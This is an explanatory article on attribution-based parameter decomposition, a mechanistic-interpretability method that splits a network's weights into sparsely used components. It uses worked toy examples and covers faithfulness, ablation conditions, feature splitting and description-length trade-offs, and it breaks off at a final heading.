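# Attribution-based parameter decomposition of neural networks

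## What the method does and the problem it was built for

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) is a method for splitting the numbers that a neural network learned in training into parts that add up to the original, with the aim that each part does one job. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey developed it at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and published it in January 2025. Their paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, presents it as a contribution to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a network has learned. Training produces these algorithms as a very long list of numbers with no obvious divisions, so researchers have to decide what the parts are before they can explain them.

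### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output mostly by multiplying and adding. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which stay fixed after training. The intermediate results, which vary with the input, are called activations.

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. The first neuron has weights 2 and 1, the second has weights 1 and −1:

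$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 3), the first neuron computes 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 and the second computes 1·1 − 1·3 = −2. The network then applies a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so gives (5, 0). Two output weights, 1 and 4, combine these values into 1·5 + 4·0 = 5. This computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

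A backward pass works from the output towards the input and computes gradients. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The first neuron's second weight has a gradient of 3 because it multiplies the input 3, so raising it from 1 to 1.01 raises the output from 5 to 5.03. Both of the second neuron's input weights have a gradient of 0 because ReLU has switched that neuron off. Training repeats this cycle many times, moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Gradients only describe the effect of small changes, though. Raising the second neuron's first weight from 1 to 4 switches the neuron on and takes the output to 9, which the gradient of 0 doesn't predict.

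The network's six weights form its parameter vector, (2, 1, 1, −1, 1, 4), which is a point in a six-dimensional parameter space. On the input (1, 3), setting the second neuron's three weights to zero leaves the output at 5, so half of the vector is unused on that input. APD depends on the hope that large networks are similar, with most of their mechanisms unused on any one input.

### Outer products, rank and singular values

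The outer product of two vectors is the matrix that holds every product of an entry from one with an entry from the other. For the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 1) it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps the vector (1, 1) to (4, 8), which is four times (1, 2). It maps (1, −3), which is at right angles to (3, 1), to zero. Its output depends only on the input's component along (3, 1) and is always a multiple of (1, 2), so the matrix has rank 1. The matrix *W* above has rank 2 because it can be written as a sum of two outer products but not as a single one.

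Rank counts a matrix's independent directions, regardless of how strong they are. A matrix with 3 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 2, even though its second direction has almost no effect. Singular values measure these strengths. Any matrix is a sum of outer products whose reading directions are all at right angles to one another, as are their writing directions, and the singular values are the strengths of those outer products. They are 3 and 0.01 for the diagonal matrix, and about 7.07 and 0 for the outer product above.

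### Why neurons, heads and layers looked like the wrong parts

A network's architecture already divides it into neurons, layers and, in language models, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Braun and colleagues accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate, but they object that it would be far longer than necessary and that its units would be muddled, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Attention heads present the same problem, since one head may do several jobs and several heads may share one. There is also evidence that some representations span more than one layer.

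The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three features using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are spaced evenly around a circle. When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its projection onto each of the other two directions is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the network recovers the correct values. When the first two features appear together, each one measures 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. The first dimension also responds to all three features, so it can be hard to interpret by itself.

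Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are in practice, and some of the dissent comes from Goodfire, the company that Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey later joined. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread the classic examples. In his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main function. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting as relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026).

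Other measurements on the same side are firmer, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned features meant to replace them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass of a larger Qwen model, and its language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%.

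I think these results weaken one half of the premise behind APD, that individual neurons often mix unrelated concepts, though they don't bear on attention heads. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. A neuron can be perfectly interpretable even when the computation it contributes to is spread over dozens of others, and APD was meant to handle that spreading.

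### Sparse dictionary learning and the complaints against it

When the APD paper appeared, the most popular way to deal with polysemantic neurons was sparse dictionary learning, which analyzes a network's activations rather than its weights. The best-known version is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers record one layer's activations on a large amount of text, then train a second, smaller network to rewrite each recorded vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has dimensions. On the three-feature layer above, a successful autoencoder would return the three directions. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. In both cases, researchers look at what activates each dictionary entry (a "latent") and name it.

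The case against sparse autoencoders came from Sharkey, who is best known for early work developing them. It is still the authors' own argument, and parts of it remain unresolved.

One complaint is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary produces more and finer latents, with no size at which it has clearly found the network's own units. Braun and colleagues imagine a layer that only applies one linear map to its input. A transcoder could keep describing that layer with ever more specialised latents, each active more rarely than the last, although the layer performs a single operation. In a related example, some networks place the days of the week in order around a circle. Sharkey told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that seven separate directions describe this more clumsily than one two-dimensional object does.

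Autoencoders also introduce reconstruction error, because their rewritten activations never quite match the originals. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the day into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that converting the drop in prediction quality into computing power is hard to do properly, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

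The third complaint concerns feature geometry, the way latents are arranged relative to each other. The latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to latents for German things, for physics and for famous people. If latents were the basic units of the computation, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. Sharkey hypothesizes that the directions are similar because later parts of the network apply the same "German" computation to all the German things. If so, finding the computations would also explain the geometry. He conceded to Filan that this might only postpone the problem, since the computations could have an unexplained geometry of their own.

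A more basic objection is that activations are the results of a computation, and a list of results does not explain how the network got them. Olah, a founder of the field, has compared a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. In these terms, dictionary learning catalogues the memory. To recover the program, researchers still have to work out how the latents in one layer produce those in the next, and training the dictionaries does not keep those connections few or simple. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) support this objection in later work at Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They point out that even a perfect set of features would have to be connected through a space with too few dimensions, so large connections can appear between features that never interact in practice.

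### Splitting the weights instead

Sharkey told Filan that APD grew out of his own work with sparse autoencoders, where he had run into conceptual and practical problems, and Bushnaq's search for a theoretical foundation for decomposing networks. The paper's statement of contributions credits Sharkey with the idea of splitting the weights into sparsely used directions. Bushnaq developed the method for estimating which parts the network uses for a given input, and Heimersheim and Mendel looked for flaws in the idea.

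The method writes a network's parameter vector as a sum of other vectors of the same length, called parameter components, and trains them towards three goals at once: they should add up to the original weights, few of them should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The six-weight network shows what a good answer looks like:

$$(2, 1, 1, -1, 1, 4) = (2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1, -1, 0, 4)$$

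The first component alone gives the right output, 5, on the input (1, 3), and the second alone gives the right output, 16, on (1, −3). Some inputs, such as (1, 0), need both. Each component is also simpler than the whole, because its share of *W* has rank 1, while *W* has rank 2. This split happens to follow the neurons, but APD doesn't require it to. A component can include part of one weight in an early layer and part of another several layers later.

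That freedom matters in Braun and colleagues' example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible might belong to many neurons scattered over several layers, so no list of neurons or layers would pick them out cleanly. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space still implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, but removing the vector entirely should not affect the output for inputs unrelated to the sky. The example illustrates what they expect to find; they did not locate such a vector in a real language model.

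APD was presented as a first version and tested on toy networks. On release, Apollo Research described it as too sensitive to its settings to use on large language models. Researchers have since applied successor methods to language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

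## Faithfulness: mechanisms as vectors that add up to the weights

Any mechanisms a network learns are stored in its parameter vector, so Braun and colleagues think it natural to look for them among vectors with the same number of entries. They also argue that parameter space has the right properties to represent mechanisms.

### What parameter space has room for

A mechanism should do some of what the network does, so its vector should lie between the target network's vector, which does everything, and the zero vector, which does nothing. A footnote in the paper defines "in between" as being shorter than the target network's vector and having a positive cosine similarity with it, meaning that the angle between them is under 90 degrees. Both components of the six-weight network above qualify. Their lengths are about 2.4 and 4.2, against 4.9 for the whole, and their cosine similarities are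 0.5 and 0.87. But half of the parameter vector, (1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2), also qualifies, even though it is the same network with its outputs cut to a quarter. The definition is therefore too loose to pick out mechanisms, and APD doesn't enforce it directly.

A parameter vector can by construction span neurons, attention heads and layers, but whether mechanisms in real networks do so is an empirical question. A later method provides some evidence that they span attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose a four-layer language model, and in the matrices that determine which earlier words each second-layer head attends to, they found no piece confined to a single head. They call this weak evidence by itself, but when they removed the interaction between one pair of pieces, attention to recent words collapsed in every head that had shown it. The case for layers is less clear,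 because APD measures a component's simplicity layer by layer and may therefore penalize a computation more for spanning several.

Several components can use the same neuron, so there can be more components than neurons, although Braun and colleagues expect the number of weights to set an upper limit. A component can also be multidimensional, since its matrices can have any rank. Sharkey gave Filan the example of a network that compresses its input, rotates the result and expands it again. Every input uses the whole rotation, so a good method should keep it as a single component. The APD paper left multidimensional mechanisms to future work, and a similar test, with an identity matrix in place of the rotation, was first run on the successor method.

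These arguments are all about capacity. They make it reasonable to look for mechanisms in parameter space, but they don't show that a real network's mechanisms are single vectors or that those vectors combine by addition.

### The loss, and what it leaves open

APD trains its components to add up to the target network's weights by penalising the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_i \Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

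Here θ\* is the target network's parameter vector, P₁ to P_C are the components, and *i* runs over the individual weights. If the components of the six-weight network added up to (2, 1, 1, −1, 1, 3.9), the loss would be 0.1², or 0.01. The paper sometimes divides the loss by the number of weights, which only changes its scale. Braun and colleagues treat all the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, together as one extra component that is always active.

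The faithfulness loss compares weights and does not depend on the network's inputs. Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, usually use "faithfulness" in a behavioural sense, meaning that a circuit gives the same outputs as the full network. Components that add up to the target weights must behave like the target when all of them are present. Matching outputs is only weak evidence of matching weights, though, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling the first neuron's input weights in the six-weight network and halving its output weight gives (4, 2, 1, −1, 0.5, 4). Every output stays the same, but the faithfulness loss is 5.25.

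The loss allows a component to have a negative value where the network's weight is positive, as long as other components make up the difference. Filan found it strange that a mechanism could be three times one parameter, minus two times another, plus half of a third. Sharkey replied that researchers shouldn't assume in advance that individual weights or neurons are the natural units. If the network's nonlinear functions favour particular neurons, he expected APD to reveal that, though he wasn't sure that any part of the training objective explicitly encourages this.

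There is a good reason to allow negative values. Consider a purely linear layer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the left-hand component gives the full answer, (3, 3), and the right-hand component gives zero. On (1, −1), the right-hand component gives the full answer, (1, −1), and the left-hand component gives zero. If the layer only receives multiples of these two inputs, this is the only split in which each input needs one component and the other outputs zero. The right-hand component has entries of −0.5 where the network's weights are 1. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition also produces such negative entries, and people still find its results meaningful.

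### Why adding up is not enough

The faithfulness loss is very easy to satisfy, because all but one of the components can be chosen freely and the last set to whatever is missing from the sum. Braun and colleagues use this to construct a hypothetical decomposition that looks excellent but is useless. It consists of "expert" networks, each good at one task but unrelated to how the target network does it, plus a remainder that makes the components sum to the target network's weights.

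The six-weight network is large enough to show the problem. It outputs 5 on the input (1, 3), using its first neuron, and 16 on (1, −3), using its second. Now invent two experts that each use the wrong neuron and ignore the second input:

$$E_1 = (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 1), \qquad E_2 = (16, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$$

E₁ outputs 5 on (1, 3) and E₂ outputs 16 on (1, −3). The remainder is R = (−14, 1, −4, −1, 0, 3), and the three vectors add up exactly to (2, 1, 1, −1, 1, 4). Each input needs one component, and each expert's share of the input matrix has rank 1. The remainder is more complicated, but no input needs it, and APD charges only for the components in use. Yet the experts contain nothing about how the network works. The trouble appears when some of the supposedly unused components stay in:

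| Components kept | Output on (1, 3) | Output on (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 16 |
| Only the expert for that input | 5 | 16 |
| Both experts | 21 | 21 |
| The expert for that input and the remainder | 0 | 0 |

With the genuine split from the previous section, (2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 4), the outputs stay at 5 and 16 no matter how much of the unneeded component remains, because ReLU sets that component's neuron to zero.

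Braun and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition. If a component is really unused on an input, it should be possible to ablate it by any amount, in any combination with the other unused components, without changing the output:

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{used}} P_c + \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{unused}} m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*) \quad \text{for every choice of } m_c \in [0,1]$$

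The multiplier *m* is 1 for a component left intact and 0 for one removed completely. Under this condition, two components that cancel each other out both count as used if removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both leaves it unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues later gave a more extreme version of the counterexample, with one made-up component for every input in the training data. This is effectively a lookup table, which someone could write without looking inside the target network. They also explain that the strict condition lets researchers build up an account of the whole network from accounts of single inputs. If one set of components explains the network's behaviour on one input and another set explains it on a second, the condition ensures that the two sets together still give the right output on both. The two experts above fail this requirement because together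 they give 21 in both cases.

### How closely APD checks the condition

Checking the condition directly is infeasible because 99 unused components can be kept or removed in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, not counting partial ablations. APD instead uses gradients to estimate each component's effect, selects the components with the largest attributions, and trains them to reproduce the output.

With this estimate, APD would penalize the decomposition into the experts above. On the input (1, 3), the gradient of the output with respect to the six weights is (1, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0). Multiplying it entry by entry with each component and adding up the products gives 0 for E₁, 21 for E₂ and −11 for the remainder. APD would select E₂, which outputs 16 instead of 5, and this error would incur the penalty.

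But the trick is easy to repair by having each expert use the correct neuron while still ignoring the second input. The experts are then (5, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 16, 0, 0, 1), and the remainder is (−3, 1, −15, −1, 0, 3). Their attributions are 10, 0 and 0 on (1, 3), and 0, 68 and −36 on (1, −3). APD would select the right expert both times and find no error, although the two experts together still output 21 on both inputs. More varied inputs would expose these particular experts. On (1, 2), for instance, the network outputs 4 but the first expert still outputs 5. Even so, APD can accept a decomposition that the strict condition rejects. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) moved closer to the condition by training on randomly chosen values of the multipliers.

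Even the strict condition doesn't guarantee a complete account. Suppose a network has a mechanism and a backup that gives the same result. One of them is enough to reproduce the output, so a method that looks for as few components as possible can leave the other in the remainder, where ablating it does no harm. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test for such missing backups, for use on later methods that keep an explicit remainder. The test looks for pieces whose removal badly damages the decomposed circuit but does much less damage to the full network, which suggests that something outside the circuit can do the same job. In a toy model built with redundancy, the decomposition missed many pieces of the attention layers that had a counterpart in the remainder. Among decompositions of more realistic behaviour, one for code using the Python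 libraries numpy and pandas seemed complete, while another for CSS, the language that styles web pages, showed preliminary signs of missing backups.

### The assumption of parameter linearity

Braun and colleagues define linear parameter decomposition as any method that splits a network's weights into components that approximately add up to the weights and approximately meet the strict ablation condition. Such a method can recover a network's mechanisms only if the mechanisms combine in this way, which the paper calls the assumption of parameter linearity.

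The argument for the strict condition comes from theories of computation in superposition, which describe how a network could compute more functions than it has neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer network that takes *m* yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present. The number of neurons it needs grows roughly as *m*^(2/3). With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and *m*^(2/3) is 100, though the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its outputs have a small error. Braun and colleagues note that existing frameworks for fitting many circuits into one network add the circuits' weights together, so the strict condition should hold up to an error about as large as the noise from superposition.

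I think this shows only that someone could build a network this way. Whether training produces such networks is still an empirical question, and Braun and colleagues describe the support as tentative. In their toy network, ablating random combinations of unused components mostly had little effect.

The assumption is hard to disprove because every network satisfies both requirements trivially if the whole parameter vector counts as a single component. Sharkey accepts that APD might return a single component for networks trained on modular addition, where every mechanism may be active on every input. The assumption is a substantial claim only if the components must also be simple and few of them can be active on each input. The clearest counterexample would be a network whose separate mechanisms researchers already know, but for which no set of simple vectors both adds up to the weights and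 survives ablation. Failure to decompose a large language model would be weaker evidence, because the training procedure might have missed a good decomposition.

Letting unused components shift the output slightly also causes trouble. Suppose 1,000 of them each shift it by 0.01, half up and half down. The shifts cancel when all the components are present and disappear when all are removed, but removing only the downward ones raises the output by 5. An adversarial search can look for the worst combination, and in the 2026 language model such searches did eventually wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every possible attack, since requiring that could rule out short descriptions that are right in nearly all cases. They admit having no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations a researcher would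 realistically want to perform.

### Does faithfulness prevent feature splitting?

Braun and colleagues claim that APD avoids feature splitting because its components have to add up to the original weights. A transcoder can keep splitting a layer that only applies one *d*-dimensional linear map into more features. They argue that APD would do best with a single *d*-dimensional component for this layer, since with any extra components the sum would no longer match the weights.

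Braun and colleagues' argument holds as long as no remainder is added to the components. Suppose a layer doubles a two-dimensional vector, and its inputs always point in one of the three evenly spaced directions from the superposition example: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) or (−0.5, −0.87). A specialised component for each direction would double that direction and ignore everything at right angles to it. Together, the three components would triple every vector instead of doubling it. Scaling them down by a third fixes the sum, but then the component for (1, 0) returns only (1.33, 0) instead of (2, 0).

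If the three components stay at full strength and a fourth is added that multiplies every vector by −1, the sum is exact again, and one rank-1 component is enough for each input. If APD selects one component per input, it will select the correct one, because that component has the largest attribution. The split is then better than the single two-dimensional component by APD's own criteria, because both reproduce the weights and the outputs perfectly, but the specialised components have half the rank. Requiring components to add up to the weights therefore doesn't prevent feature splitting, at least when the inputs are this restricted.

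A stricter rule is that ablating the unneeded components in any combination must leave the output unchanged. On the input (1, 0), leaving in the component for (−0.5, 0.87) breaks this rule, because it changes the output from (2, 0) to (2.5, −0.87). In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues credit this rule, rather than the requirement that components sum to the weights, with preventing feature splitting. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* makes the related observation that if a needed component is split in two, both halves are still needed, so the split increases the number of components in use and the penalty with it.

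In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the claim by decomposing their language model four times, allowing between half and four times as many pieces as in their main run. Each decomposition used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, with roughly the same sparsity and accuracy. When they gave transcoders larger dictionaries, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence for a method that trains on the ablation rule, but it doesn't repair the original argument for APD, which was never tested in a comparable way.

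In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a critic argued that the method could not split a matrix into more pieces than the larger of its two dimensions, and so would fail on a layer that handles 500 concepts with 200 neurons. One of the method's developers disagreed, saying that a very preliminary run on a tiny language model had already produced far more pieces than that. The paper's formula does allow more pieces than the critic's limit, but results from the larger 2026 model don't clearly show that this happens. About 10,000 pieces stayed in use across 24 matrices, each with at least 768 rows and 768 columns. That is an average of roughly 415 pieces per matrix, although individual matrices could still exceed the limit.

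The critic also asked about five features in superposition that all pass through one rotation, and thought the useful answer would be five rank-1 pieces. The developer thought splitting the rotation would be a mistake, because the layer does the same thing to the entire space. The strict condition also rules out splitting it, for the same reason as in the doubling example. But it allows splitting a 2 × 3 matrix whose columns are the three directions above and whose inputs are three separate numbers, usually with only one nonzero. The matrix has rank 2, so singular value decomposition returns at most two pieces, but each column can be its own component. When a feature is absent, its column multiplies zero, so removing any part of that column doesn't change the output.

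## Description length: why components should be few and simple

An undivided network passes every test in the previous section, so APD also needs a criterion for when to split a network and when to stop. Braun and colleagues take this criterion from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. For example, a higher-degree polynomial fitted to a set of points takes more bits to write down but leaves smaller errors to record, so the best degree is the one with the lowest total number of bits.

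APD aims to minimise the description length of the mechanisms a network uses on each data point, averaged over the training data, according to Apollo Research's post announcing the method, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*.

### The cost of describing one input

Suppose a decomposition has *C* components, each a rank-1 matrix in a single layer, and someone wants to record how strongly each one affects the output on a particular input. Writing down every strength with α bits of precision takes αC bits. If most strengths are zero, listing only the active components, whose strengths are nonzero, is shorter, even though each entry needs another log₂(C) bits to identify its component. With 1,024 components and 8 bits of precision, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of five active components takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits. The short list takes fewer bits as long as no more than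 455 components are active.

Components can also have a higher rank or span several layers. Braun and colleagues treat these as bundles of rank-1 pieces that share one index, so a bundle costs log₂(C) bits once and α bits for each unit of rank. The description length for an input *x* is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

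where P with subscripts *c* and *l* is component *c*'s matrix in layer *l*. This separates into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \log_2 C \times (\text{active components}) + \alpha \times (\text{their total rank})$$

The left-hand term measures minimality and the right-hand term measures simplicity. Both are counts that change in discrete steps, so gradient descent can't optimize them directly, and APD trains on substitutes instead.

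The six-weight network illustrates the trade-off between the terms. With α = 8, the undivided network needs no index and has a total rank of 3 (2 for the input matrix and 1 for the output weights), so its description takes 24 bits on every input. Splitting it by neuron gives two components that take 17 bits each (1 for the index and 16 for the rank). The inputs (1, 3) and (1, −3) need one component, which takes 17 bits, but (1, 0) needs both, which takes 34. If every input needs at least one component, the split gives a shorter description on average only when fewer than about 41% of inputs need both.

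In this derivation, α is the precision of an attribution, and the bits describe which components are active rather than the weights inside them. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues interpret nearly the same formula differently. Someone who already has the full list of components and wants to compare many inputs needs only the indices, while someone trying to understand a single input in isolation needs the matrices themselves, which take more numbers to write down as their rank grows. On this reading, α reflects how much a researcher values short explanations of single inputs relative to explanations that carry over from one input to another. The measure is still rough, because a rank-1 piece of a 3072 × 768 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to write down and a rank-1 piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536, but each adds the same α to the description length.

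### When two pieces should be one component

With C = 1,024 and α = 8 again, two rank-1 pieces that always act together require 2 × 10 + 2 × 8 = 36 bits on each input that uses them if they are separate components. Combining them into one component reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26 bits, because they share an index.

Merging has a price if the pieces sometimes act alone, since the description then includes a piece that the input doesn't need. Let both pieces be active on a share *q* of inputs, and exactly one of them on a share *r*. Their average costs per input are

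$$\text{apart: } q(2\log_2 C + 2\alpha) + r(\log_2 C + \alpha)$$

$$\text{merged: } (q + r)(\log_2 C + 2\alpha)$$

Merging saves *q* log₂(C) bits and adds α*r* bits, so it pays when

$$\alpha r < q \log_2 C$$

With the numbers above, *r* must be less than 1.25*q*, so the pieces should merge if they act together on more than 44% of the inputs that use either one. They can count as a single mechanism even if they act separately more often than together. The threshold rises to 80% when α is 40 and to 90% when α is 90. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues gives an equivalent threshold for two equally common pieces in a large dictionary.

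When larger components are merged, the added description length depends on the rank of the part an input doesn't use. If a rank-1 component is merged with a rank-50 component, the description of every input that uses only the rank-1 component includes 50 extra units of rank, or 400 bits.

Braun and colleagues describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, extra rank adds nothing to the description length, so all the components merge and APD returns the target network's parameter vector. As α grows, the extra rank from merging adds more length than merging saves on indices, even for pieces that rarely act apart, and they say that every component becomes rank 1 in the limit. The merging rule suggests one exception, because if two pieces never act apart, *r* is zero and merging them shortens the description at any finite α.

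For language models, the result also depends on which pieces count as acting together. The clustering method in the 2026 paper only checks whether pieces are active at the same position in the text. An induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier, might use one piece at the current position and another at an earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't use this kind of connection.

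### Layers, half-networks and a car

On his podcast, Filan tried the criterion on several cases where he had some idea of what the parts should be. He started with a decomposition that has one component per layer. It reproduces the network exactly, and he suspected that no rearrangement could lower the total rank. Sharkey agreed only for the unusual case in which every neuron is active on every input, which makes the whole network effectively a chain of linear maps.

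The formula leads to a stronger conclusion than Sharkey's. If every input uses every layer, merging the layers always saves bits. Even in this unusual case, the best description has the whole network as one component.

Filan and Sharkey then considered a three-layer network that is really two networks side by side, each handling half of the inputs. To put numbers on this, suppose that each layer has rank 20, with 10 belonging to each half, and keep C = 1,024 and α = 8:

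| Decomposition | Active components per input | Their total rank | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 60 | 490 |
| One component per layer | 3 | 60 | 510 |
| Two per layer, cutting across the halves | 6 | 60 | 540 |
| Two per layer, matching the halves | 3 | 30 | 270 |
| One component per half-network | 1 | 30 | 250 |

Splitting a network in the wrong places is worse than not splitting it. Nearly all of the saving in description length comes from leaving out the half of the network that an input doesn't use. Joining the layers within each half saves another 20 bits.

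Filan was more troubled by the example of a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever someone is driving, yet anyone would call them different parts. Describing them together is no more complex than describing them separately, and it needs one component instead of two, so APD might merge them.

Sharkey replied that it depends on what the car is for. If the goal is to get from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it changes nothing, so it isn't part of the mechanism. The engine and the brakes are easier to separate, because a car doesn't need its brakes when it isn't braking. Filan pointed out that a mechanic could test the speedometer with the car on a treadmill, where the steering wheel doesn't matter. He concluded that APD needs inputs varied enough to show each mechanism working without the others, and Sharkey agreed.

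By the merging rule, though, the inputs that distinguish two parts have to be common in the data, not just present, for the parts to stay separate. Suppose the treadmill tests make up 1% of the data and both parts are in use the rest of the time. If each part has rank 1, keeping them separate requires α to be at least 10 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 990 bits. At α = 8, the tests would have to make up more than half of the data. A researcher could therefore change the decomposition just by including more of these tests, without changing the network.

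Networks trained on group multiplication are a harder case, because Filan knew of work by Wilson Wu and others that already explains how they compute their answers. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations and reflections of a square, and the network learns which single operation has the same effect as two given ones. Sharkey gave the same answer for these networks as for modular addition, that APD might return the whole network. He said he was willing to accept this, since these networks are unusual and are trained very differently from language models.

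APD separates parts of a network that some inputs can do without, and these aren't necessarily the steps of an algorithm. If a calculation always runs through the same five steps, APD has no basis for separating them, even if that would be useful to a reader. Sharkey accepted that researchers would still need other methods to work out what happens inside a large component.

### How the choice of inputs matters

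Filan suggested that researchers might wrongly think their inputs are varied enough. Sharkey thought some dependence on the inputs was unavoidable, because decomposing a network means decomposing what it does, which depends on its inputs. For a large language model, he would use the model's own training data, then check whether the result stayed the same on a reshuffled version, on a large enough subset and on more adversarial subsets. He expected the results to stop matching at some point.

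This is a reasonable test, but the merging rule implies that some components will fail it for harmless reasons. A subset of medical text, for instance, could have a different balance of *q* and *r* from the full data, so pieces close to the threshold would merge in one decomposition but not in the other. A change in components far from the threshold would be more worrying.

Later researchers have also used this dependence. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* introduces a method for recovering only the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power than decomposing the full model.

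### Why count components per input?

If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each input uses only three components but the network has six. Filan asked why APD minimises the number of components used on each input rather than the total number.

Sharkey first answered that APD does favour a small total, because training averages over many inputs and so rewards components that several inputs share. Filan couldn't see where that reward would come from, since training on each input only improves the components selected for it. The formula supports Filan's objection, because if all the components are rank 1, each of the two inputs has a description length of 54 bits whether or not they share a component.

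They ended up with a different explanation. If the network really uses the same weights for both inputs, training pushes components 1 and 2 to become duplicates of the same part of the network. The faithfulness loss then penalizes keeping both, unless another component cancels one of them.

Another reason not to minimise the total over the whole dataset instead is that doing so would never justify splitting the network. When matrices add up to a given matrix, their ranks add up to at least its rank, so the undivided network always has the lowest total rank as well as the fewest components.

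Counting per input leaves out the bits needed to write down the components themselves. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues omit these bits because they are needed only once and become negligible over a large dataset. That works for a fixed list of components, but not for the lookup table described earlier, which has one invented component for every input and so grows with the data. Suppose the three-layer network above has a million training inputs, and each invented component has rank 1 in every layer. The lookup table then takes about 20 + 24 = 44 bits per input, against 250 for the two half-networks. Minimizing description length alone would select the lookup table, so the ablation condition has to exclude it.

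The 2026 method does have a penalty that depends on the whole dataset, but it favors more splitting. The penalty is slightly larger for one piece active on half of the inputs than for two pieces, each active on a quarter, combined. This addresses a case that rank misses. Two rank-1 pieces that write in the same direction add up to another rank-1 piece, so if they never act together, they take 18 bits per use whether or not they are merged. The original formula gives no reason to separate them even if their functions are unrelated, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such double-purpose pieces in some of their decompositions. They justify the penalty by arguing that frequently used pieces need more bits of precision, because any error in them affects more inputs.

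### Why description length doesn't settle the settings

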